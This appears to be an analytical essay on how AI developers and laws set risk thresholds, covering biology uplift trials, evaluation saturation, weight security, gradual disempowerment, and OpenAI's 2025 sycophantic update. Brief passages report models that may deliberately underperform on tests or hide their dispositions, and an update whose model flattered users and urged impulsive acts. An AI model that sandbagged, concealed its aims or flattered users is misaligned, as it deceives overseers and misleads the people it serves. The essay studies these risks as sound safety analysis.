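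OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm than California does. If its "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions of dollars" mean at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, the threshold is 40 times California's for the number of people harmed and 200 times for financial damage. But OpenAI doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, as California does, so neither definition is stricter in every case. An autonomous cyberattack that seriously injured 60 people would count as catastrophic in California but fall far short of OpenAI's threshold. Three thousand deaths from bad medical advice over a year would meet OpenAI's threshold for severity, but California would not count them because they didn't result from a single incident.

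California's act doesn't define "incident", so some cases are difficult. Suppose an AI agent, running without supervision, cheats a million people out of $1,100 each in a month. The total is $1.1 billion, and the act's list of conduct includes theft by false pretense. A lawyer could argue that this was one incident because one agent ran one scheme, or a million incidents because there were a million thefts.

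In other cases, the list of conduct matters more than the number of incidents. If a faulty update led a medical chatbot to recommend wrong doses for a week and 60 people died, a court might well treat the update as a single incident. The deaths would probably still fall outside the definition, because the chatbot had not helped with a weapon, committed anything resembling a listed crime or escaped anyone's control. The harm from a biased hiring model is even further from meeting the definition, since rejected applicants lose income and opportunities, which are hard to describe as injury or damage to property.

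Building this kind of law around incidents is practical because reporting deadlines need a start date. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days of discovering it, and to New York within 72 hours. A bias that builds up over thousands of hiring decisions has no obvious date from which to count. Legislators can also address other harms separately. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, noted that some states were focusing on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. The single-incident rule is a sensible way to decide what developers must report quickly, but it is a poor guide to which harms are largest.

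### How small harms could build to a catastrophe

Some writers argue that accumulated harms could be as severe as any sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh starts from a definition by the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Such a catastrophe ends humanity or permanently destroys its potential. Under what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, it would come from an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing the resources it needs for a goal its makers specified badly.

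In her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause limited disruptions in different parts of society. These disruptions interact. For instance, disinformation weakens the trust a government needs to manage an economic crisis. Each disruption leaves society less able to recover from the next. Eventually a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to another, and the collapse becomes irreversible.

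Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then, fabricated content has made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Years of manipulation have left people too distrustful to organize a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

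Her hypothesis therefore includes a triggering event, which in this scenario is a major cyberattack. Capability thresholds already cover that danger, so a developer that kept to its cyber threshold might prevent this collapse. But the underlying weakness would remain, and a weaker society could fall to a smaller shock, including one unrelated to AI. The damage a model can do also depends on how fragile its surroundings are, so a level of cyber capability that was tolerable in a resilient society might be far too dangerous in the one Kasirzadeh describes.

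Critics might say that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, and points to how Covid-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel quickly, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies and supply chains recovered.

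The other objection is that nobody can track or predict how so many small disruptions will combine. Kasirzadeh responds that the complexity is realistic, and that it calls for monitoring to detect compounding effects and early signs of instability. She accepts that such monitoring needs significant development, and which warning signs to look for is still an open question. In a footnote, she suggests using risk assessments, past trends and expert consensus to set critical thresholds for social risks, and updating them regularly. She leaves the values to other work, so the objection still applies to anyone who wants to write an if-then rule today.

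Her governance proposals also differ by type of risk. For the decisive risk from superintelligence, she recommends centralized control of advanced AI development, with international monitoring. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system. Although she argues that gradual risks can also be existential, she does not propose to address them by limiting what a single model can do.

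### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument that doesn't depend on a triggering event, a sudden jump in capabilities or an AI system that plots against people. It starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions can't function without human work and thought. For example, a government that depends on taxes from its citizens' wages has a reason to keep those citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content.

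If AI can do the same work more cheaply, this dependence weakens. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to companies that don't. Workers see less point in training for jobs that machines may soon take, which speeds up the replacement. Wages fall as a share of the economy, and people have less influence as consumers. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, and it may have new ways to influence what they believe.

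In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain wealthy, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but lose control over what the economy produces and why. In the worse one, people can't afford land, energy and food because AI systems outbid them. This could plausibly end in human extinction, even if no single decision along the way looked like a catastrophe.

New technology has usually made people better off, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over only narrow tasks, and people were still needed for the rest. They also argue that people might not be able to stop what was happening even if they noticed it, because the pressures reinforce one another. For example, voters could try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from AI would use their growing wealth to influence lawmakers and public opinion.

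This second reply challenges one of the main reasons for waiting to see how slow harms develop, which is that society has time to react. In his example of AI-assisted fraud, Karnofsky assumed that banks would notice their losses and improve their defenses. In gradual disempowerment, the institutions that would have to respond are losing their reasons to act for people. Having more time helps little if society is also becoming less able to react.

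The argument's conclusion is alarming but far from certain, because it depends on a long series of conditions: AI must replace most human work, governments must fail to redistribute the gains, and people must lose political power along with economic power. The last step is not automatic, since many retired people do no paid work but still vote in large numbers and successfully defend their pensions. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retired people live in societies that still depend on other people's labor, and that nobody has seen what happens when that dependence ends. This is a fair answer, but it also means there is little direct evidence on either side.

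A developer could write a capability threshold for this risk. Google already has one for AI research, which a model reaches when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at roughly the same cost. A similar threshold could cover accountants or civil servants. Deciding what the developer should do when a model crosses it is much harder. The harm would come from lawful work that customers want, so refusing dangerous requests wouldn't help, and a company that withheld its model would probably lose those customers to a competitor.

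An outcome threshold for governments might fit better. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to estimate the degree of disempowerment, and they cite labor's share of US output, which they put at around 60 percent for more than a century. A legislature could decide in advance to raise taxes on capital and pay the proceeds to citizens if labor's share fell below a chosen level. This would keep the if-then form but bind the state, which controls taxation, rather than the developers.

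### Whether safety is a property of the model

A different challenge concerns the misuse risks that seem to suit thresholds best. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of an AI model, because whether an output does harm depends largely on the context. In one of their examples, a criminal who wants a phishing email to steal people's passwords can ask a model for what looks like ordinary marketing copy. The criminal then adds the dangerous link without using the model, so email filters and web browsers are better placed to stop the attack.

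The same reasoning extends to weapons. An explanation of how to grow a virus might help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist, and what the terrorist can do with it depends on laboratories, materials and public health defenses. If so, catastrophic misuse also depends on who uses a model and where, which makes it look less different from diffuse harm.

Google accepts much of this. When it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers how widely it will release the model, what other public models can already do and how often people have tried similar attacks. A small private release may carry much less risk than a public one. Google also considers society's defenses when it recommends how securely developers should store model weights. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it argues that automated defenses and social adaptation make the most expensive security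 unnecessary.

Still, some capabilities raise the risk in almost any realistic setting. One of OpenAI's Critical thresholds is the ability to help an expert develop a new biological threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents. OpenAI requires safeguards for such a model "irrespective of deployment plans", and promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. Cautious deployment doesn't limit what a thief can do with a stolen copy of the weights.

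Catastrophic and diffuse risks also differ in how many failures it takes to cause severe harm. If 1,000 people try to get help with a biological weapon and safeguards stop 99.9 percent of them, one person still gets through, and that may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If a biased model would have harmed a million people, a correction that protects 99.9 percent of them still leaves a thousand affected but prevents nearly all of the total harm.

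Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that risk depends on more than the model, but a capability threshold can still be useful if the capability would be dangerous in so many plausible settings that the developer should prepare before knowing which will occur. A biased hiring model doesn't meet that condition. It harms nobody in a laboratory, few people at a company filling one vacancy, and many if thousands of employers adopt it, so a sensible limit would have to account for how widely employers use it.

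## How precisely dangerous capabilities can be measured

The case for capability thresholds also assumes that testers can tell before release whether a model has a dangerous ability. In cybersecurity they often can, because they can check whether an attack works. The evidence on biological weapons is much less clear. Even outsiders with deep access to a company's data have struggled to tell whether its models have crossed a threshold for automated AI research. Developers have usually responded to such doubts by adding safeguards anyway, which is easier when the safeguards are fairly cheap.

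### From question sets to limit evals

More expensive tests for biological risk generally come closer to the real danger. The cheapest are question sets that cover factual knowledge and short tasks, such as working out why an experiment failed. A computer can grade them within hours.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how useful it would be to an attacker. They can ask follow-up questions and catch errors that an automatic grader would miss. But specialists know which answers to trust, so they have to guess how well a beginner would have done.

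An uplift trial replaces that guess with a safer version of Karnofsky's ideal experiment. Some trials take place entirely on computers, while participants in the most expensive ones spend weeks in a laboratory.

Karnofsky's limit evals are the hardest feasible tests. For cyberattacks, he suggests giving the model to experts like those who staff a moderately funded state program. They would attempt difficult attacks on organizations that had agreed to take part, then explain how they got in. For weapons, he cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory challenged new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

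Even a limit eval can't establish for certain that a model has a dangerous capability, because a model that passes one might still give little help to a real attacker outside a controlled setting. Karnofsky responds that the developer would then have no practical way left to check, so it should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act accordingly.

### Why passing an easy test proves little

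A biology exam can rule out a dangerous ability more easily than it can confirm one, and a pass becomes even weaker evidence as models improve. Suppose testers think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has the ability, and that 99 percent of models with the ability pass the exam. As long as only 10 percent of models without the ability pass, both results are informative. A fail cuts the chance to about 0.1 percent, and a pass raises it to about 52 percent.

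Now suppose that models have improved, so that 90 percent of those without the ability pass too. A pass then raises the chance that a model has the ability only from 10 to about 11 percent. A fail would still be reassuring, but hardly any model fails. Evaluators call such a test saturated, and most quick tests of biological knowledge are now nearly saturated. Even a fail can mislead if the testers prompted the model poorly or the model deliberately underperformed.

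### Alarms below the threshold

Developers use safety buffers to allow for some of these errors. For its automated tests, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached the real threshold. A model that reaches one of these scores gets a slower and more expensive examination, which can include expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. Google's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose.

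The size of the buffer should depend on how fast models are improving, how often the developer tests them and how noisy the tests are. Suppose a score of 80 marks the dangerous level, scores rise by 10 points a quarter, the next full assessment is two quarters away and a measured score can be 5 points too low. The developer should then set the alarm threshold no higher than 55.

This calculation works only if someone knows that 80 is the dangerous level, and nobody knows the dangerous level for a question set. A buffer can allow for noise and for progress between tests, but it can't show which biology exam score corresponds to the ability to guide someone through making a weapon. To find that out, researchers have to watch people use the models.

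### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have access to the internet only. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial tested what the models could do for a user without them.

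Participants had 156 hours, split into 39 four-hour sessions, to attempt five laboratory tasks without human guidance. The tasks used a harmless stand-in to model the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The judges did not know which group each participant was in. Before the work began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed the three central tasks.

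Only four members of the model group (5.2 percent) and five members of the internet group (6.6 percent) succeeded. The ratio between the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models having cut the success rate by about three quarters, having multiplied it by about 2.6, or anything in between.

The other results showed some signs of a benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The gap was wider and significant among people who attended nearly every session, though dropouts make that comparison less reliable than the original randomized one. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model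 and estimated that access to AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, with an 85.5 percent probability that the effect was positive.

Computer-based tests found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to weapons risk. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they outperformed experts who had only the internet. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't making full use of the models.

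Hong and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why results differ between computer tests and laboratory work. Experts write the usual test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. In their trial, 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image to the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone doesn't seem to improve laboratory performance.

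These results give a developer little reason to treat a high exam score as proof of danger, but they also don't show that the models of mid-2025 were safe. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of about 1 to 13 percent, and Karnofsky suggested that a "substantial" chance of making a weapon might begin at 10 percent. His imagined attacker would have perhaps six months instead of the trial's 156 hours, but would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out.

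### How many people a trial needs

The trial was too small mainly because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent with the internet and 40.4 percent with models, a difference large enough to detect with about 75 people per group. At the rates they observed in the internet group, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

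A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 5 and 10 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 431. A slightly more exact version gives 435.

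Researchers would therefore need about 870 people, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. If each person worked for 156 hours, the trial would take almost 136,000 hours of laboratory time. Detecting a jump from 5 to 20 percent would take only about 75 people per group, so a trial the size of the 2025 one can detect a fourfold effect fairly reliably but will usually miss a doubling. A doubling could still matter a great deal, because among 1,000 determined attackers it would mean 100 successes instead of 50.

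Small trials are particularly poor at ruling out a danger. A result of "no significant difference" may mean that the model makes no difference or that the trial was too small to find one. A developer that wants to show a model is below the threshold should check whether an effect as large as the upper end of the confidence interval would be tolerable.

Tracking each step can provide more information from the same number of people, since someone who reaches step six of eight has shown more than someone who never started. Hong and colleagues recommend this for future trials. But finishing matters most, and the researcher has to assume that people who got further would eventually have finished.

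Even a perfect trial wouldn't settle how much uplift is too much. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that the wording of companies' thresholds, such as "meaningfully improved assistance" or "significantly" enabling a non-expert, left a lot of room for interpretation. If researchers established that a model raised success by exactly 40 percent, people could still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold. A developer could resolve that disagreement by putting a number in the threshold.

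### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

Anthropic reported much the same difficulty in February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It wrote that preset capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't establish whether they had passed it.

Anthropic gave biology as an example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models knew enough to pass most of its quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported an extensive laboratory trial but found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The Cambridge trial had the same problem with timing. OpenAI released GPT-5 while participants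 were still at work, and the results came out almost six months after the last session.

This frustrated one of the policy's original purposes. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed an important threshold, other companies and governments would have a reason to act together. A company has a much weaker case for joint action if it can say only that its model might be dangerous.

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic separated the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include an ambitious list matching capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic sets out its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals. It will grade its progress toward these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. The policy also requires Risk Reports, which explain how a model's capabilities, the threat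 models and the safeguards fit together and give an overall assessment of the risk. In some circumstances, outside experts must review these reports.

Vague measurement was one of three reasons Anthropic gave for the change, so critics of capability thresholds could reasonably cite this as a case in which it undermined the whole approach. The other two reasons were a political climate hostile to regulation and higher-level safeguards that a single company might be unable to provide. On the safeguards, Anthropic cited RAND's assessment, in a report, that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Clear measurements wouldn't have solved that problem and might have made it more urgent, because Anthropic would have known for certain that it needed protection it couldn't build.

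### Cyberattacks and automated research in 2026

Cyber capabilities are easier to measure because the test can be almost the same as the dangerous task. A tester can give a model real software on an isolated computer and see whether the model can find and exploit an unknown flaw. If the exploit works, the tester has observed the ability directly instead of inferring it from an exam score.

This may help explain why OpenAI took only weeks to go from suspecting that Astra had reached the company's critical cyber level to concluding that it had. A laboratory trial in biology would have done little more than recruit participants in that time. But the Hugging Face breach showed that a company can underestimate a model before testing is complete. Measuring a model's ability also doesn't establish how much damage would follow, since defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first.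 Karnofsky considered the case for very high damage weaker for cyber risks than for some others.

Automated AI research has been much harder to assess, because coding tasks cover only part of a research team's work and researchers may misjudge how much AI helps them. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers about early-2026 tools, the median answers implied that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, but METR saw reasons to doubt that the effect was so large.

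Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR examined that argument along with some unpublished material, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

In June, METR (2026) tested a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR wanted to find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but the tasks weren't hard enough to provide one. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on the model's occasional misreading of detailed instructions and its poor choices in an open-ended research task, and partly on general trends and information from Anthropic. METR said a more confident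 assessment would need more time, tests and information.

Anthropic's own tests had the same trouble. Its best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by the time it published its next Risk Report in August, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company still rated the risk as low, though with less confidence. The opening chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since the previous report.

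METR then received much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgments are compatible, since a developer sets an early warning below the level of serious danger. They also show that a well-informed outsider can agree with a company about the danger and still doubt its judgment about whether its own threshold has been crossed.

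More data did not remove the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can see METR's conclusions but can't check most of the reasons for them.

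### When the danger depends on propensity

Thresholds for loss of control raise a further problem, because a capable model poses this risk only if it is also disposed to act against its developers' intentions. Testers have to measure that disposition, which the model might conceal. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for doing this. Companies report how their models score on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

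Anthropic's August report rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR had less faith in the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

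This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Still, their reasoning implies that the estimate will become less reliable as models improve. If a model is considered safe mainly because its abilities are limited, a more capable successor needs a different argument, and Anthropic's methods for measuring propensity aren't yet good enough to support one.

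### Acting on doubt

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, called ASL-3, although it had not established that the model needed them. In July, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies applied safeguards because they could not rule out the danger.

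Supporters can therefore argue that thresholds are useful even when measurement is vague, just as a smoke alarm is useful despite false alarms. By its own account, Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost, and the need to comply pushed it to build better classifiers. Later evidence also made the precaution look wiser. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2026 that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for weapons. Amodei's statement gives no figures for the trials, so the results are hard to compare with the weak effects in Cambridge.

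How likely a model must be to have a dangerous ability before a developer should act depends heavily on the cost of acting. Suppose a model with the ability would cause $10 billion of expected damage if released without safeguards. Filters that cost $50 million and prevent the damage are worth installing if the chance that the model has the ability is above 0.5 percent. A pause that prevents the same damage but costs $5 billion is worth it only if the chance is above 50 percent. If testing leaves the chance between 20 and 70 percent, the developer should install the filters but can't yet tell whether a pause is worth its cost.

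The size of the possible harm matters just as much. With $1 trillion of expected damage, the $5 billion pause would also be worth it at any probability above 0.5 percent. But a company pays most of the cost of its own pause, while other people would suffer most of the damage, so it has a reason to demand stronger evidence than society would want. Vague measurements make it easier to demand more evidence, because the company can truthfully say that nobody has shown its model to be above the threshold.

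Companies have so far responded to uncertainty in different ways. OpenAI slowed Astra's development before it knew whether the model had reached the critical level, so a company will sometimes accept a burdensome measure because it is unsure. But that delay lasted weeks, and OpenAI could see how to end it. Anthropic faced higher levels that might have required it to stop for much longer, and it dropped its commitment to pause while the evidence was still unclear.

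Acting on doubt can also stop the rule from distinguishing between models. If every advanced model passes the easy biology tests and no harder test can show that it is safe, then every advanced model needs the safeguards. They become a permanent requirement, which also burdens legitimate biologists. This may well be justified for biological weapons, but it loses one of the original attractions of if-then commitments, which was that they would not restrict models that posed no danger. The precaution also achieves little if the safeguards have gaps. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed, and it raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result.

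Vague measurement does the most damage when the next safeguard is expensive and only the company judges the evidence. A threshold can work without a precise test when safeguards are affordable.

This weakens the argument that only catastrophic risks should have thresholds because they can be measured. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new chatbot gives false medical answers 10 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the old one. The same arithmetic applies, but the developer needs 435 answers from each chatbot instead of 435 people in each half of a laboratory trial, and it can collect them in an afternoon. The medical questions might not represent real use well, but a biology exam could have the same problem. The stronger reason to set a threshold for biological weapons is that the possible harm is large and permanent enough to justify acting on weak evidence.

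## Safeguards prepared in advance and corrections made afterwards

Another argument for the current division of risks is that safeguards against catastrophes take so long to build that developers must start before the danger exists, whereas they can notice and correct diffuse harms afterwards. The claim about catastrophes holds up well. But developers can correct a diffuse harm only if someone notices it while they still control the model.

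### Safeguards that take years to build

Karnofsky reserved if-then commitments for risks without a quick, cheap fix. He named three safeguards that are hard enough to justify such a commitment: reliably stopping users from getting dangerous behavior out of a model, protecting the model's weights from thieves who may have inside help, and preventing or detecting a model's pursuit of power against its developers' wishes. When he wrote in 2024, no developer could do the first reliably, and he saw no guarantee that any would by a given date.

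A filter that blocks questions about weapons is hard to build because it also has to let harmless questions through. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million biology questions a day and only 100 are dangerous. A filter that wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones will turn away about 100,000 legitimate questions a day. Cutting that error rate to 0.01 percent reduces the number to about 1,000, but the filter must still catch an attacker who rewords a question or splits it into innocent-looking parts. To find gaps, developers have people attack the filter, then they repair it and repeat the process. Google uses a similar repeated process for a wider set of safeguards, including account checks, monitoring and rewards for people who report flaws.

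Some safeguards must be ready before training starts. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky noted that a developer that wants to keep knowledge of weapons out of a model has to remove all the relevant data before the training run. If it misses some, it may have to repeat a long and expensive run. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective as later defenses at stopping people from retraining a model for harmful uses. Removing them may also weaken the model's useful abilities.

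Protecting the weights takes even longer. RAND (2024) interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five levels of security according to the attackers each should stop:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops most professional hackers who make a moderate effort.
- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.
- Level 4 stops most standard operations by the leading state hackers.
- Level 5 stops most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

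At level 3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy. Level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, which may require changes to how data centers are set up. At level 5, the company keeps the weights on an isolated network except when customers are using the model. RAND warned that some of these measures could take years, so a company that waits for a worrying test result before starting may not have them ready in time.

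Companies are still well short of the top levels. OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below level 3, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Google recommends level 4 for a model that can fully automate AI research, so by that standard neither company would currently be ready for one. Three years of if-then commitments may have sped up security work, but they haven't ensured that it will finish in time.

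The reason for this effort is that a developer can't recall a leaked model. Websites can delete the copies they host, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep and share them. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began giving researchers access. A thief also avoids most of the cost of building a model. RAND cited an estimate of $78 million to train GPT-4, but less than half a cent to have it process about 750 words. But as of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a closed model's weights. The case for very strong security therefore rests more on what a theft would make possible than on past thefts.

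Diffuse harms can be just as hard to correct when a developer publishes a model's weights. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), misuse incidents have risen steeply, particularly cyberattacks and sexual abuse material, including fake nude images of real people. Models with public weights are involved in many of these incidents. Each fake image may harm only one person, but the developer can't update the copies of the model that people are using to make more. A developer who plans to publish weights therefore has to look for such problems before release, even if none of them could cause a catastrophe.

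### The cost of waiting

A simple formula can help show when waiting is reasonable:

loss from waiting = harm per day × (days to detect + days to repair) + lasting harm

Repair means fixing or withdrawing the model. Lasting harm is harm that repair does not stop or reverse, such as an outbreak that continues after the developer has blocked the attacker. The table shows the formula applied to three invented cases.

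| Case | Harm per day | Days to detect and repair | Harm in that time | Lasting harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist releases a pathogen with a model's help | $100 million | 10 | $1 billion | $1 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| Users quickly notice a faulty chatbot update | $10 million | 4 | $40 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| Nobody notices a biased hiring model for years | $10 million | 2,000 | $20 billion | $5 billion | $25 billion |

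The chatbot and the hiring model do the same harm each day, but the hiring model costs 500 times as much in total, mostly because nobody notices for so long. Halving the delay would save $10 billion in the hiring case, or 40 percent of the total. In the pathogen case, where almost all the benefit comes from preventing the attack, it would save only $500 million, or about 0.05 percent.

Likelihood matters too. A 1 percent chance of the pathogen attack has an expected cost of about $10 billion, which is less than the cost of a biased hiring model already in use. Even so, much of the effort on hiring should go into finding the bias sooner.

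Fraud is a less settled case because losses can grow while banks prepare. Karnofsky thought society might contain it by reacting to early incidents. Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs $150 million in its first month and doubles every month until banks improve their defenses. If that takes three months, the total is about $1 billion. After six months it is $9.5 billion, and after seven it is $19 billion, well above the $10 billion that Karnofsky used as his lower mark for catastrophic damage.

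His example works if banks respond quickly, which they often have reason to do because they bear the losses themselves. But when a scammer persuades customers to send the money and the customers bear the loss, their bank has less reason to hurry.

### Google's case for moderate security

Google relies partly on society's ability to respond, even for a risk its framework covers. For models that reach its exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, it recommends security level 2+, which is RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google says it doesn't go further because these harms have "lower velocity" and society has workable defenses against large-scale misuse.

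In terms of the formula, a slower harm does less damage each day, and good social defenses shorten the delay or limit the damage. But Google recommends the same level of protection for models that could help with biological and chemical weapons, even though it says that defenses against some of those weapons are hard to build and that a leak could be highly damaging. It does so because the people such a model would help most have limited resources and probably couldn't carry out a sophisticated theft. The slower pace of manipulation is therefore only a reason not to recommend stronger protection, and doesn't result in lighter protection than for weapons.

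That argument about limited resources is weaker for manipulation, because a government that wants to influence a foreign election may also have skilled hackers. Google's case then depends on the harm being slow and the defenses being good. A slow harm gives people time to respond only if they recognize it, and someone whose views a chatbot has changed may regard the new views as their own. The defenses are also unproven. Bengio and colleagues say that algorithms for detecting AI-generated content are still at an early stage, and they found little concrete evidence that most social defenses work against AI risks.

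Once a model's weights have leaked, a slow harm is no easier to stop at its source than a fast one. Society might have years to adapt to a stolen manipulative model, but Google couldn't withdraw it. Google's recommendation may still be right, since strong security has real drawbacks and the threshold is exploratory. But the recommendation needs evidence about social defenses that the framework doesn't provide.

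### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally tested whether a diffuse harm could be corrected afterwards. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Another update made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

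OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in detail. In one stage of training, the company scores a model's answers using several reward signals, then adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made this worse, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

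Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard test sets, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But sycophancy wasn't explicitly on their list of things to check, and some were more worried about tone and style.

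None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. A few experts were uneasy, but OpenAI went ahead because the numbers were encouraging.

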